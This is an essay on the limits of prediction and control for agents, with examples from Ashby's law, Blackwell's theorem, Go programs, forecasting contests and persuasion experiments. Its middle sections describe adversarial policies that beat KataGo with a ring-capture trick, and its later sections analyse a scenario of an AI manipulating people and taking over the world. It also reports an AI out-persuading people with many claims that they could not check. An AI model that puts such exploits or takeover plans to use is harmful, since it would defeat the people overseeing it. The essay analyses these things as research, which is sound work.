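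But a rock doesn't do anything. An agent that acts has to spend energy, memory and time on its own repair, and it can't use them for anything else. It can also meet a disturbance it has no response for, or notice one too late. The outcomes in Ashby's law are the values of what he called essential variables, such as body temperature, which must stay within limits for an organism to survive. An agent that fails to regulate these loses all its other powers too. This doesn't prove that every embodied agent will eventually be destroyed, but an agent that could be destroyed against its will is not omnipotent.

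### Tools, allies and a redesigned world

Many of these limits apply only to an agent with fixed equipment, and real agents can overcome them by building tools, recruiting allies and changing their surroundings. Tools give an agent more responses and sensors give it more information, so together they can solve both sides of its problem with the dial. An ally on Mars can steer the vehicle without a delay.

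Redesigning the environment can be even more effective, because it reduces the number of responses an agent needs. A harbour wall calms the water so that nobody has to react to each wave, and a railway track removes most of the problem of steering. In Ashby's formula, both increase K. Building the wall still takes energy, and the sea will slowly wear it away, but deciding where to put it requires much less knowledge than countering every wave.

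Better equipment lets an agent put larger numbers into the inequalities, but they still apply, because an agent together with all its tools is still a finite part of the world. Wolpert's proofs treat the combination as a single, larger device. A larger agent also has more parts to coordinate. An agent 300,000 kilometres across would need at least a second to send a signal from one side to the other, so it could not react as a whole faster than that.

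Allies add to an agent's power only while they cooperate. If they can refuse, the agent depends on their choices. If the agent can force every choice they make, they are effectively its tools.

Better technology can't extend the limits set by distance. A better spacecraft can get closer to the speed of light but can't exceed it, and building one takes time. If an agent spent a million years preparing a faster fleet, light could reach slightly fewer galaxies at the end of that time than at the start.

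## How one agent can know and do more than another without being perfect

The limits on prediction and control apply to every agent, but agents can still differ greatly in what they know and can do. An agent has relative superiority over another if it knows or achieves more, without knowing or achieving everything. Achieving more often has a clear meaning, such as winning more games, but knowing more is harder to define because most agents know some things that others don't.

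### What it means to know more

Counting bits doesn't settle who knows more. Suppose four cups each cover a fair coin. Ann has looked under three of them and Ben under the fourth. Ann has three bits of information and Ben has one, but Ben would win any bet about the fourth coin.

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information by how much they help with decisions. By his standard, source A is at least as good as source B if someone who uses A can expect to do at least as well as someone who uses B in every possible decision, whatever the options, the payoffs and the odds beforehand. Nobody could check every decision, but Blackwell proved that A meets this standard exactly when B is a noisier copy of A. In that case, someone who saw only A's reports, and not the truth, could reproduce B's pattern of errors by altering some of those reports at random.

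Formally, let P(x|s) be the probability that A reports x when the world is in state s, and let Q(y|s) be the probability that B reports y in that state. B is a noisier copy of A if there are probabilities N(y|x), the same in every state, for which

Q(y|s) = Σ N(y|x) P(x|s)

for every y and s, where the sum is over A's possible reports x.

Suppose Ann has a rain forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, on wet days and dry days alike. Ben gets the same forecast from a prankster who reverses one report in three at random. Ben's report is right if Ann's was right and the prankster left it alone (0.8 × 2/3), or if hers was wrong and the prankster reversed it (0.2 × 1/3). These add up to 0.6, so Ben's report is right 60 per cent of the time. Blackwell's ranking would be the same if Ben instead had his own instrument that was right 60 per cent of the time in both kinds of weather, because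 the ranking depends only on how often each source makes each error.

Half of the theorem is easy to prove. If Ben's source, B, is a noisier copy of Ann's source, A, she can match anything he does by adding the noise herself, so she never has to do worse. It is harder to prove that if adding noise can't turn A into B, then B is better for some decision. The proof treats everything achievable with A as a convex region, meaning one without dents. If B makes something achievable outside that region, a flat surface can separate it from the region, and the surface's slope gives the payoffs for a decision in which B does better.

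"At least as good" allows for ties. Suppose it rains on 70 per cent of days and Ben only wants to guess the weather correctly. His 60 per cent signal doesn't help him, because rain is still more likely than not when the report is "dry". He should guess rain every day, which will make him right 70 per cent of the time. Ann should follow her signal, which will make her right 80 per cent of the time. In a place where it rains on 90 per cent of days, they should both ignore their signals and guess rain.

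Blackwell's test cannot rank many pairs of sources. Suppose one medical test detects everyone who has a disease but gives a positive result for half of all healthy people. Another test never gives a positive result for a healthy person but misses half of those who are ill. If half the people tested have the disease, each test provides about 0.31 bits of information about whether a person is ill. But neither is a noisier copy of the other. Someone using the first test to imitate the second could never call a healthy person ill. Because healthy people can get either result on the first test, this would mean calling nobody ill. A doctor should prefer the first test if a missed case would be fatal and the treatment is harmless, and the second if the disease is mild and the treatment is dangerous.

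Most pairs of people can't be ranked by their overall knowledge. A heart surgeon and a plumber, for example, each know things the other doesn't. But Ann knows more than Ben if she knows everything he knows and something else. Even Wolpert's theory allows Ann's device to infer Ben's conclusions when his device can't infer hers.

Blackwell's theorem also assumes that both people make the best possible use of their information and that nobody else reacts to it. Both assumptions can fail for an embedded agent. A person with a huge archive and an hour to search it may do worse than a person with one relevant page. Extra knowledge can even hurt the person who has it if other people know about it. If insurers believed that Ann could foresee which houses would burn down, they would refuse to insure hers.

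### Data, computing, methods and means

One agent can do better than another because it has better data, more computing power, better methods or more means of action. The board game Go helps to separate these advantages. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Both see the whole board and follow the same rules, so any difference in their data comes from what they learned beforehand, for instance by studying an opponent's earlier games.

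KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, plays better when it computes more. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores what might happen next in steps called visits. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that without search, one version of the network is about as strong as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits per move, the same network is much stronger than the best human players.

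Better methods can achieve more with the same amount of computing. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks of ten blocks each on the same million human games. One had an ordinary design, and in the other three blocks were transformers, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Both had five seconds per move, and they played 2,000 games each against four versions of KataGo. The ordinary network won 53.6 per cent of its games, and the one with transformers won 60.9 per cent.

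Having one particular move at a critical moment can matter more than having many moves overall. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested agents that had learned small games, including simplified poker, by playing against themselves. An adversary then removed some of their legal moves. In the poker games, choosing which moves to remove was 2.2 times as effective as removing them at random when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective when it had 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training.

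An advantage in one area can make up for a weakness in another. In Go, a weaker player often begins with extra stones on the board, and these additional means of action compensate for worse judgement. But this has limits. In the example of Ashby's dial, the agent's stronger motor was useless without a better sensor.

### How a small edge accumulates

An agent with a small advantage in each round of a game can be almost certain to win in the long run. Suppose Ann has a 55 per cent chance of winning each round, whatever happened in the earlier rounds. Her chance of winning a majority of the rounds approaches 100 per cent as the number of rounds grows.

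| Number of rounds | Ann's chance of winning most of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

If a player wins 55 per cent of rounds, her expected lead grows in proportion to the number of rounds, n, but the typical effect of luck grows only in proportion to √n. After 101 rounds, her expected lead is about 10, and luck typically changes it by about 10 in either direction. After 1,001 rounds, her expected lead is about 100, and luck typically changes it by only about 32. A player who wins 51 per cent of rounds has a fifth of that edge and needs about 2,500 rounds, roughly 25 times as many, to have the same 84 per cent chance of coming out ahead that the first player has after 101.

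An agent can be clearly superior to its opponent and still lose often. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for an online war game in which players see only part of the map. The agent won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as its best player ever. Although the agent lost about a quarter of these games, it would win a best-of-eleven match about 96 per cent of the time if the games were independent.

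The calculation fails if the rounds are not independent. If a single hidden fact decides every round, such as whether Ann knows the answer to Ben's favourite opening, she is no more likely to win most of 1,001 rounds than to win one. It also fails if a loss can end the game. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake in each round has a 36 per cent chance of surviving 101 rounds and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving 1,001, however many rounds it wins.

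### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, pointed out that we can expect a stronger player to win without predicting that player's moves. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player who tries to guess the next move can only choose the one that looks best to him, so he would make the same guess for Kasparov as for the grandmaster. But because he believes Kasparov is stronger, he can still predict that the game will end in one of the many possible positions where Kasparov has won, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

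A weaker chess player should expect some of Kasparov's moves to surprise them, because anyone who could always predict his next move could play as well as he does by making it. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), AlphaGo's "Move 37" went against centuries of conventional wisdom about the game.

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict where they will end up, because he knows his friend wants to get him there, can drive and knows the way. He called this remarkable, but a reader replied that the same is true of any control system. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather.

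The reader seems to be right, and Ashby's dial shows why. If an agent can return the dial to 0 from any position, the final position is easy to predict, but the agent's response is as hard to predict as the disturbance, because each disturbance needs a different response. A thermostat can do this too, but only for temperature. Kasparov's results are more impressive because his opponents are trying to stop him.

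Our confidence in a stronger agent depends partly on its record. We expect Kasparov to win at chess because he has beaten similar players in similar conditions. His record is weaker evidence of how he would do against an opponent unlike any he has met.

### Where perfection is possible

Perfect play is possible in a few small games. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 possible positions, and a patient child can learn never to lose. Draughts has about 5 × 10^20 positions. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues, who had worked on the game since 1989, completed a proof that neither side can force a win. They had to examine only about 10^14 positions, because most cannot arise if one side plays well. From the start of a game, their program can always get at least a draw, so no agent will ever beat it, however intelligent it is.

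A task's ceiling is the best performance any agent could reach on it, given what can be measured and done. The ceiling in draughts is exact because the rules fix every possible position, both players see the whole board, and nothing outside the game affects the result. A program that plays draughts perfectly still could not foresee events outside the game, such as a power cut.

Even when a game is proven to end in a draw under perfect play, players who never lose can differ in how often they win. Several moves may preserve the draw, and some of them are more likely to lead a beginner into a mistake. The proof establishes the best possible result against a perfect opponent, so a program that never loses could still get better at beating weak ones.

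It is hard to tell how close a player is to perfect if nobody knows what perfect play would be. According to *Analysing KataGo* (2024), John Romein and Henri Bal used a database of perfect play to check two leading programs for awari, a board game in which players sow seeds around a row of pits and capture them. The programs, Marvin and Softwari, which people had assumed were almost perfect, had chosen a correct move in only 82 and 87 per cent of cases. Although a wrong move does not always lose the game, both programs had more room to improve than anyone had thought.

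Nobody has solved Go on the full board. It has about 10^172 possible positions, and Lloyd estimated that all the matter within the cosmic horizon could store only about 10^90 bits, so a complete table of best moves could not be stored. Even on a 9 × 9 board, the best available analysis is still changing. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most of the openings KataGo rated as draws have kept that rating since 2024, but that its ratings of some other lines have changed a great deal.

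### Beaten by a player that amateurs can beat

Wang and colleagues showed that a Go program far above human level can lose reliably to a very bad player. They trained an adversary against a fixed copy of the program, KataGo, and the adversary learned only from its own moves. While planning, it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's likely replies. The adversary could therefore collect data about its opponent, which KataGo had no chance to do.

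Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, though it was trained with only 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a rule against such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

The researchers then trained a second adversary against the corrected program. This adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Even without the new rule, KataGo with 4,096 visits per move lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games to it. More searching helped, but with ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour on an expensive home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99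 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

The adversary plays Go badly. Human amateurs can beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. These results form a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so no single scale of playing strength could predict them all. People can also use the adversary's trick without a computer. A Go expert on the team learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

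### Four years of repairs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it against the trick by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions with rings of stones. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used just 32 visits per move. But after more training, the adversary won 47 per cent of its games against the repaired program, which used 4,096 visits per move.

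Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program. The first defence was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued into 2024. The second was nine rounds of training in which they trained an adversary to find a new attack, then trained the program to resist it. The third was a new Go program built with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that nearly all Go programs used. Convolutional networks mainly combine information from neighbouring points, so they might fail to recognise a large ring.

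| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo before any defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

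All the attacks in the table use rings, which differ in size and shape in ways that hardly matter to a human player. Tseng and colleagues also found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot legally recapture at the crucial moment. An adversary using this trick won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo used 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

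The defences made attacks harder. One new adversary won 81 per cent of games against the program from the arms race at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that another adversary's win rate against KataGo fell from 65 per cent at 4,096 visits to 27 per cent at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues found that learning to resist any one attack takes little computing. In their arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely.

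The transformer program lost to the same trick, so convolutional networks can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method. A program that practises only against itself never meets an opponent that judges positions differently, so it can learn a way of judging whether stones are safe that almost always works but fails badly for rings.

Ju and colleagues also tested their mixed network on ring positions from 24 of the games published by Wang and colleagues. The chance of a successful attack fell from 70 per cent with the ordinary network to 24 per cent with the mixed one. They did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, so this shows only that it resists an old attack better. KataGo gained transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, describes them as significantly stronger at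 essentially the same speed. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to train new adversaries against them, so it is not clear whether the weakness remains.

### A head start of two stones

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. He said he chose this handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). Shin had five hours for each game. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, in which it can reportedly consider 26,000 variations (Korea JoongAng Daily, *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*).

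Shin lost the first game, then won the other two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a human might need six handicap stones. Shin said afterwards that he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two. Three games are too few to show whether he could, since a player with an even chance in each game would win at least two of them half the time. But the result suggests that KataGo's lead over the best human, at 20 seconds per move, is smaller than many believed.

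Shin had spent months studying KataGo, and he seems to have won by protecting his head start, not by using the ring trick. The expert on Wang's team, a much weaker player than Shin, used it to beat an earlier version of KataGo even after giving it a nine-stone head start. KataGo's lead over a human, measured in stones, therefore depends on whether the human knows the trick and whether that version of KataGo can resist it.

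The opponent also affects which moves are best. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a superhuman program for a kind of chess in which players see only part of the board. In one position, Obscuro can gamble on a move that wins at once at least half the time but leaves it well behind otherwise. The gamble is probably the best choice against a perfect opponent, but against a weak one Obscuro would do better to play safely and wait for mistakes. Obscuro aims for play that no opponent can exploit, so it takes the same risks against everyone. In one opening it has a small chance of losing in two moves, so even a beginner who knows the right moves could occasionally beat it.

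A claim that one agent is better than another is incomplete until it specifies the task, the opponent and the computing time. The program KataGo is better than any human at ordinary Go on even terms, with a few seconds per move. But even with an hour of computation, the versions researchers have tested are worse than a careful amateur at recognizing that a ring of their own stones is about to be captured.

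## What the limits mean for artificial agents

Every limit in the earlier sections applies to artificial agents too. They run on hardware that has a size and a location and needs electricity, and their predictions can change what people do. But an agent can be far from omniscient and still do far more than any human being. How much more depends on headroom, the gap between present human performance and the best performance possible. If people are already close to that ceiling on most tasks that matter, even an extremely intelligent machine could not do much better.

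### The case for low ceilings

A task can leave little headroom for outperforming humans because it is too easy or because it is too hard. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, illustrates this with games. Noughts and crosses is so easy that most people already play it perfectly. Planning a pinball's path over many bounces is so hard that no intelligence could do it. Chess lies between them, and computers have beaten the best human players at it since 1997.

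AI Impacts applies this to a familiar kind of story about a dangerous AI. Someone talks to an AI that has no access to the outside world. It says something that slightly changes his tone of voice with the next person he meets, which starts a long chain of events that ends with the AI taking over the world. To plan this, the AI would have to predict every link in the chain, and some would be chaotic.

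The human brain may be impossible to predict in detail. According to AI Impacts, chaos among neurons typically makes small differences grow substantially in less than a second, so even the most accurate copy that physics allows would soon stop matching the original in detail. An AI therefore could not find the perfect argument by testing thousands of them on a simulated person. From this, AI Impacts thinks it plausible that the ability to manipulate people has a fairly low limit. That inference is weak, because a shopkeeper can know that a discount will attract customers without predicting what any neuron will do.

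The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that intelligence helps more with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, than with long-term ones, where everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that good rules of thumb are also hard to find and use. Extra intelligence may help less in a chaotic setting but still help. Chief executives may also owe their jobs partly to other qualities, such as charisma. The Swedish data compare people in different jobs, so they don't show whether a more intelligent chief executive runs a company better.

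Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, makes a similar case about national security. During the Cuban missile crisis, American spy planes did not fly over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that there were no offensive missiles there, because the Soviet Union had never done such a thing before. Brenner thinks a system trained on past events would tend to make the same mistake. He adds that governments react to one another's moves, whereas the weather doesn't change because people prepare for it. These are good reasons to expect surprises, but weaker reasons to think that people are near the limit of what can be predicted, since the analysts who got Cuba wrong were themselves human.

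In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make two testable predictions from the idea that performance on some tasks has a low ceiling. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

### Plans that need no impossible predictions

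A capable agent can choose plans that do not depend on anything unpredictable. A farmer who can't know next month's rainfall can build a reservoir, and a pinball player can keep catching the ball on a flipper. Similarly, an AI seeking power would have little reason to choose a plan that depended on something as hard to predict as someone's tone of voice.

Taken alone, the argument from chaos would also rule out progress that people have already made. The weather was as chaotic in 1800 as it is now, but people have since learned to cure infections, fly across oceans and land on the Moon. They did so by finding or building predictable parts of the world. Chaos would put the ceiling near human performance only if people had already found nearly all the useful regularities. Nobody has shown that they have, and continuing progress in science suggests that they have not. AI Impacts itself rejects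 Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people with the help of narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligent one.

An agent could have large advantages without predicting a pinball's path or reasoning better than a good engineer. If it worked 100 times as fast, it could do a century of thinking in a year. A new engineer takes years to train, but copying a trained program takes only as long as copying a file. Thousands of copies with the same knowledge could divide a project among themselves and share records exactly.

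Artificial agents can be copied, but the copies share the same faults. A majority vote among many independent advisers can be much more reliable than any one of them if each is right more often than not. If the advisers are copies that all make the same mistakes, the vote is no more reliable than a single adviser. Thinking faster also helps an agent little while it waits for a slow experiment to finish.

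### AI forecasters against professionals

In September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a website where people forecast public events. Entrants in this cup forecast, for example, the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that hundreds took part, and that those whose forecasts stayed closest to the truth for longest earned the most points. AI systems came first, second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

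The result doesn't show that AI is better than the best human forecasters, who may not have entered. The cup covers only four months, so it can't test forecasts of events years away. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the start-ups, compares such results to exhibition matches. Luck also matters when hundreds of entrants compete once, which may help explain how a small project beat better-funded ones.

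*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a stricter test in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. A negative score means the bots did worse than the professionals.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
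| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to show that either team is better. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. The best individuals are still human, since professionals took the top four places in the summer, but they held six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. Using more bots did not make a better team, as all 274 together scored 12.08 points below the professionals.

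Other comparisons support the same conclusion, with reservations. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, on that benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison and says that AI has not equalled superforecasters in Good Judgment's own client work, though it admits that this sample is small. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

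ForecastBench includes questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, checked whether forecasters improved on the market price they received with each question. By August ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, counting both AI systems and groups of people. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found none that beat the price. A market price already combines what many traders know, so forecasters can fail to improve on it even when it is imperfect, and the result is weak evidence of a limit on forecasting. The start-up FutureSearch says it has earned 6 per cent since June by betting when its AI's forecasts differ from market prices, but a few months of profit is also weak evidence that AI can beat the market.

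The main advantage of forecasting bots is the amount of research they can do. *Telling the Future* says that a language model can do in half an hour what would take its author a week, and mentions a system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single question. Developers can also give a bot only the information available before a past event, ask for a forecast, then change its instructions and ask again. People who know the outcome can't repeat a forecast this way because they can't forget what happened.

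Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, because the bots are level with the professionals, not clearly ahead. But the bots went from 20 points behind to level in about a year, and nothing in their scores shows that they will stop there. The scores only compare bots with people, so they can't show how far either is from the ceiling. If many different methods stopped improving at the same level for years, that would be better evidence of a ceiling. Separating what nobody can know from what nobody has yet worked out, as the Hindustan Times suggests, would also help.

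Not all human forecasters started near the limit of accuracy either. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days away.

### Persuasion in 19,000 conversations

The evidence on persuasion is clearer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in participants' ratings minus the change in a control group, whose members talked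 to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The test used skilled human persuaders who had a financial incentive to do well. One group was made up of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another had 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best persuader in each of these groups could win £1,000.

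| Human persuaders | Their effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was small enough to be chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

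The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

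In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, an AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased them by about 7 pence.

These effects had faded when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies a second time, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

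The study shows that more persuasion was possible in this kind of conversation than people achieved, but it doesn't show that an AI can make anyone believe anything. Of the participants who opposed a policy at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, so about half did not. The human persuaders were strangers to the participants, and people may be more persuasive face to face or with someone who trusts them. The debaters also couldn't copy and paste, so a campaigner with prepared text could reply faster than they did.

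Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests is still untested, because people lose nothing by changing an opinion about policy and very little by giving away part of a £1 bonus. The result is also compatible with AI Impacts' point about the brain, because the AI beat the experts by supplying more claims, which did not require simulating anybody. Chaos in neurons puts no obvious limit on how many claims an AI can supply.

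### Three frames of a falling apple

More thinking can sometimes make up for less data, but only up to a point. In the story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. The blogger titotal replied in 2023 that the superintelligence would have no reason to single out general relativity, because far simpler explanations would fit the frames just as well.

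Yudkowsky's claim is true but uninformative if it means only that AIXI would consider general relativity. AIXI considers every program that could produce its observations, including one based on general relativity, before the first frame arrives. The interesting question is whether the frames provide evidence for that program.

Suppose the apple is at heights h₁, h₂ and h₃ in three frames separated by equal times τ. Its average acceleration is then

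a = (h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃)/τ².

Three frames give one acceleration, and a fourth is needed to check whether the acceleration is constant. Suppose an apple falls one metre across an image 1,000 pixels high, so that each pixel represents a millimetre. In Newton's theory, gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple approaches the Earth, which changes its position by less than a ten-thousandth of a pixel. The corrections from general relativity are less than a millionth of a pixel.

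All three theories (constant acceleration, Newton's and Einstein's) therefore predict the same picture. An agent that prefers shorter programs will favour constant acceleration. If general relativity takes 100 more bits to state, it starts out about 10^30 times less probable, and the three frames do not reduce that difference.

Intelligence can't repair this, because calculation doesn't create information about the world. If an agent computes Z from its data Y, and uses nothing else that depends on X, then

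I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

This is the data-processing inequality, where X is the true theory of gravity and Y is the three frames. If the frames contain almost no information about which theory is true, neither does anything an agent works out from them. The frames may still contain millions of bits about light, fruit and grass, and a clever observer could learn much more from those bits than a person would. Yudkowsky's broader point, that people use evidence inefficiently, may well be correct.

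titotal's objection also applies less to real AI systems, which begin with a large part of what people have written down. Einstein himself did not need many new measurements. He could use centuries of earlier work, including observations showing that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. An AI with the same library might also find theories that people have missed, and experiments would still have to decide between any that predict the same existing data.

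### What extra intelligence can achieve

An agent can know how to do something and still be unable to do it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested that people should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence". In economics, the marginal return to labour is the extra output from one more worker with everything else unchanged. An extra farmhand adds little if there is no more land. Likewise, extra intelligence may add little if an agent is waiting for cells to grow, lacks data, needs a regulator's permission or faces a chaotic system. Amodei still expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, partly because an intelligent agent can find ways around such obstacles.

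Programming, for example, has a bottleneck because someone still has to decide what to build and to test the result. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

A simple model shows how this can happen. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes

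1/(1 − p + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose writing code takes 36 per cent of the time needed for a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast. Releases then come out about 1.3 times as often. Even infinitely fast coding would raise this to only about 1.56. The model fits the two figures, but it doesn't prove that this is the reason for the gap, since some of the extra code may simply not be worth releasing. Nor is the 36 per cent permanent. If AI also speeds up testing and planning, the same formula allows a much larger gain.

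There is hardly any evidence about bottlenecks for more ambitious technologies. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, discusses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's claim that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably invent things like near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that automating AI research would quickly produce much better AI. But Cotra's claim also assumes that a shortage of skilled workers is the main bottleneck for these technologies, and few people have tried to check this.

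Epoch AI proposes choosing a specific technology, stating assumptions about the AI workers, such as their number and speed, and estimating how long they would need. Such exercises have sometimes worked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space but gunpowder could not, 41 years before the first rocket got there. Epoch AI admits that it selected successful examples. It found only one public example for AI. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. Epoch AI offers no estimate, so its essay doesn't settle whether Cotra is right.

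### How much room the laws of physics leave

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group Forethought calls a rough research note, estimates how much effective compute could still grow. Effective compute counts better software as if it were extra hardware, so it doubles when a program needs half as many calculations to learn the same thing.

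| Improvement | Estimated room for growth |
|---|---|
| Better software | 10^12 times |
| Better chips | 10^6 times |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | 10^5 times |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | a further 10^9 times |

Multiplying the first three factors gives 10^23, and including the last gives 10^32.

The estimate for chips comes from Landauer's limit on erasing information. At this limit, one joule erases about 3 × 10^20 bits. If each arithmetic operation erases ten bits, a chip could perform 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today. Reversible computing could exceed that figure. The estimate for production on Earth assumes that AI's share of electricity could grow a hundredfold and that solar power could increase the electricity supply about 3,000 times.

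The software estimate is the least secure. Forethought estimates that a human uses about 10^24 operations to learn over a lifetime and assumes that a future language model will need 10^29, which suggests that at least a 10^5-fold improvement is possible. Forethought then multiplies this by between 10^4 and 10^10 because a machine could have better data and learning methods than a human. The figure of 10^12 is the middle of the resulting range.

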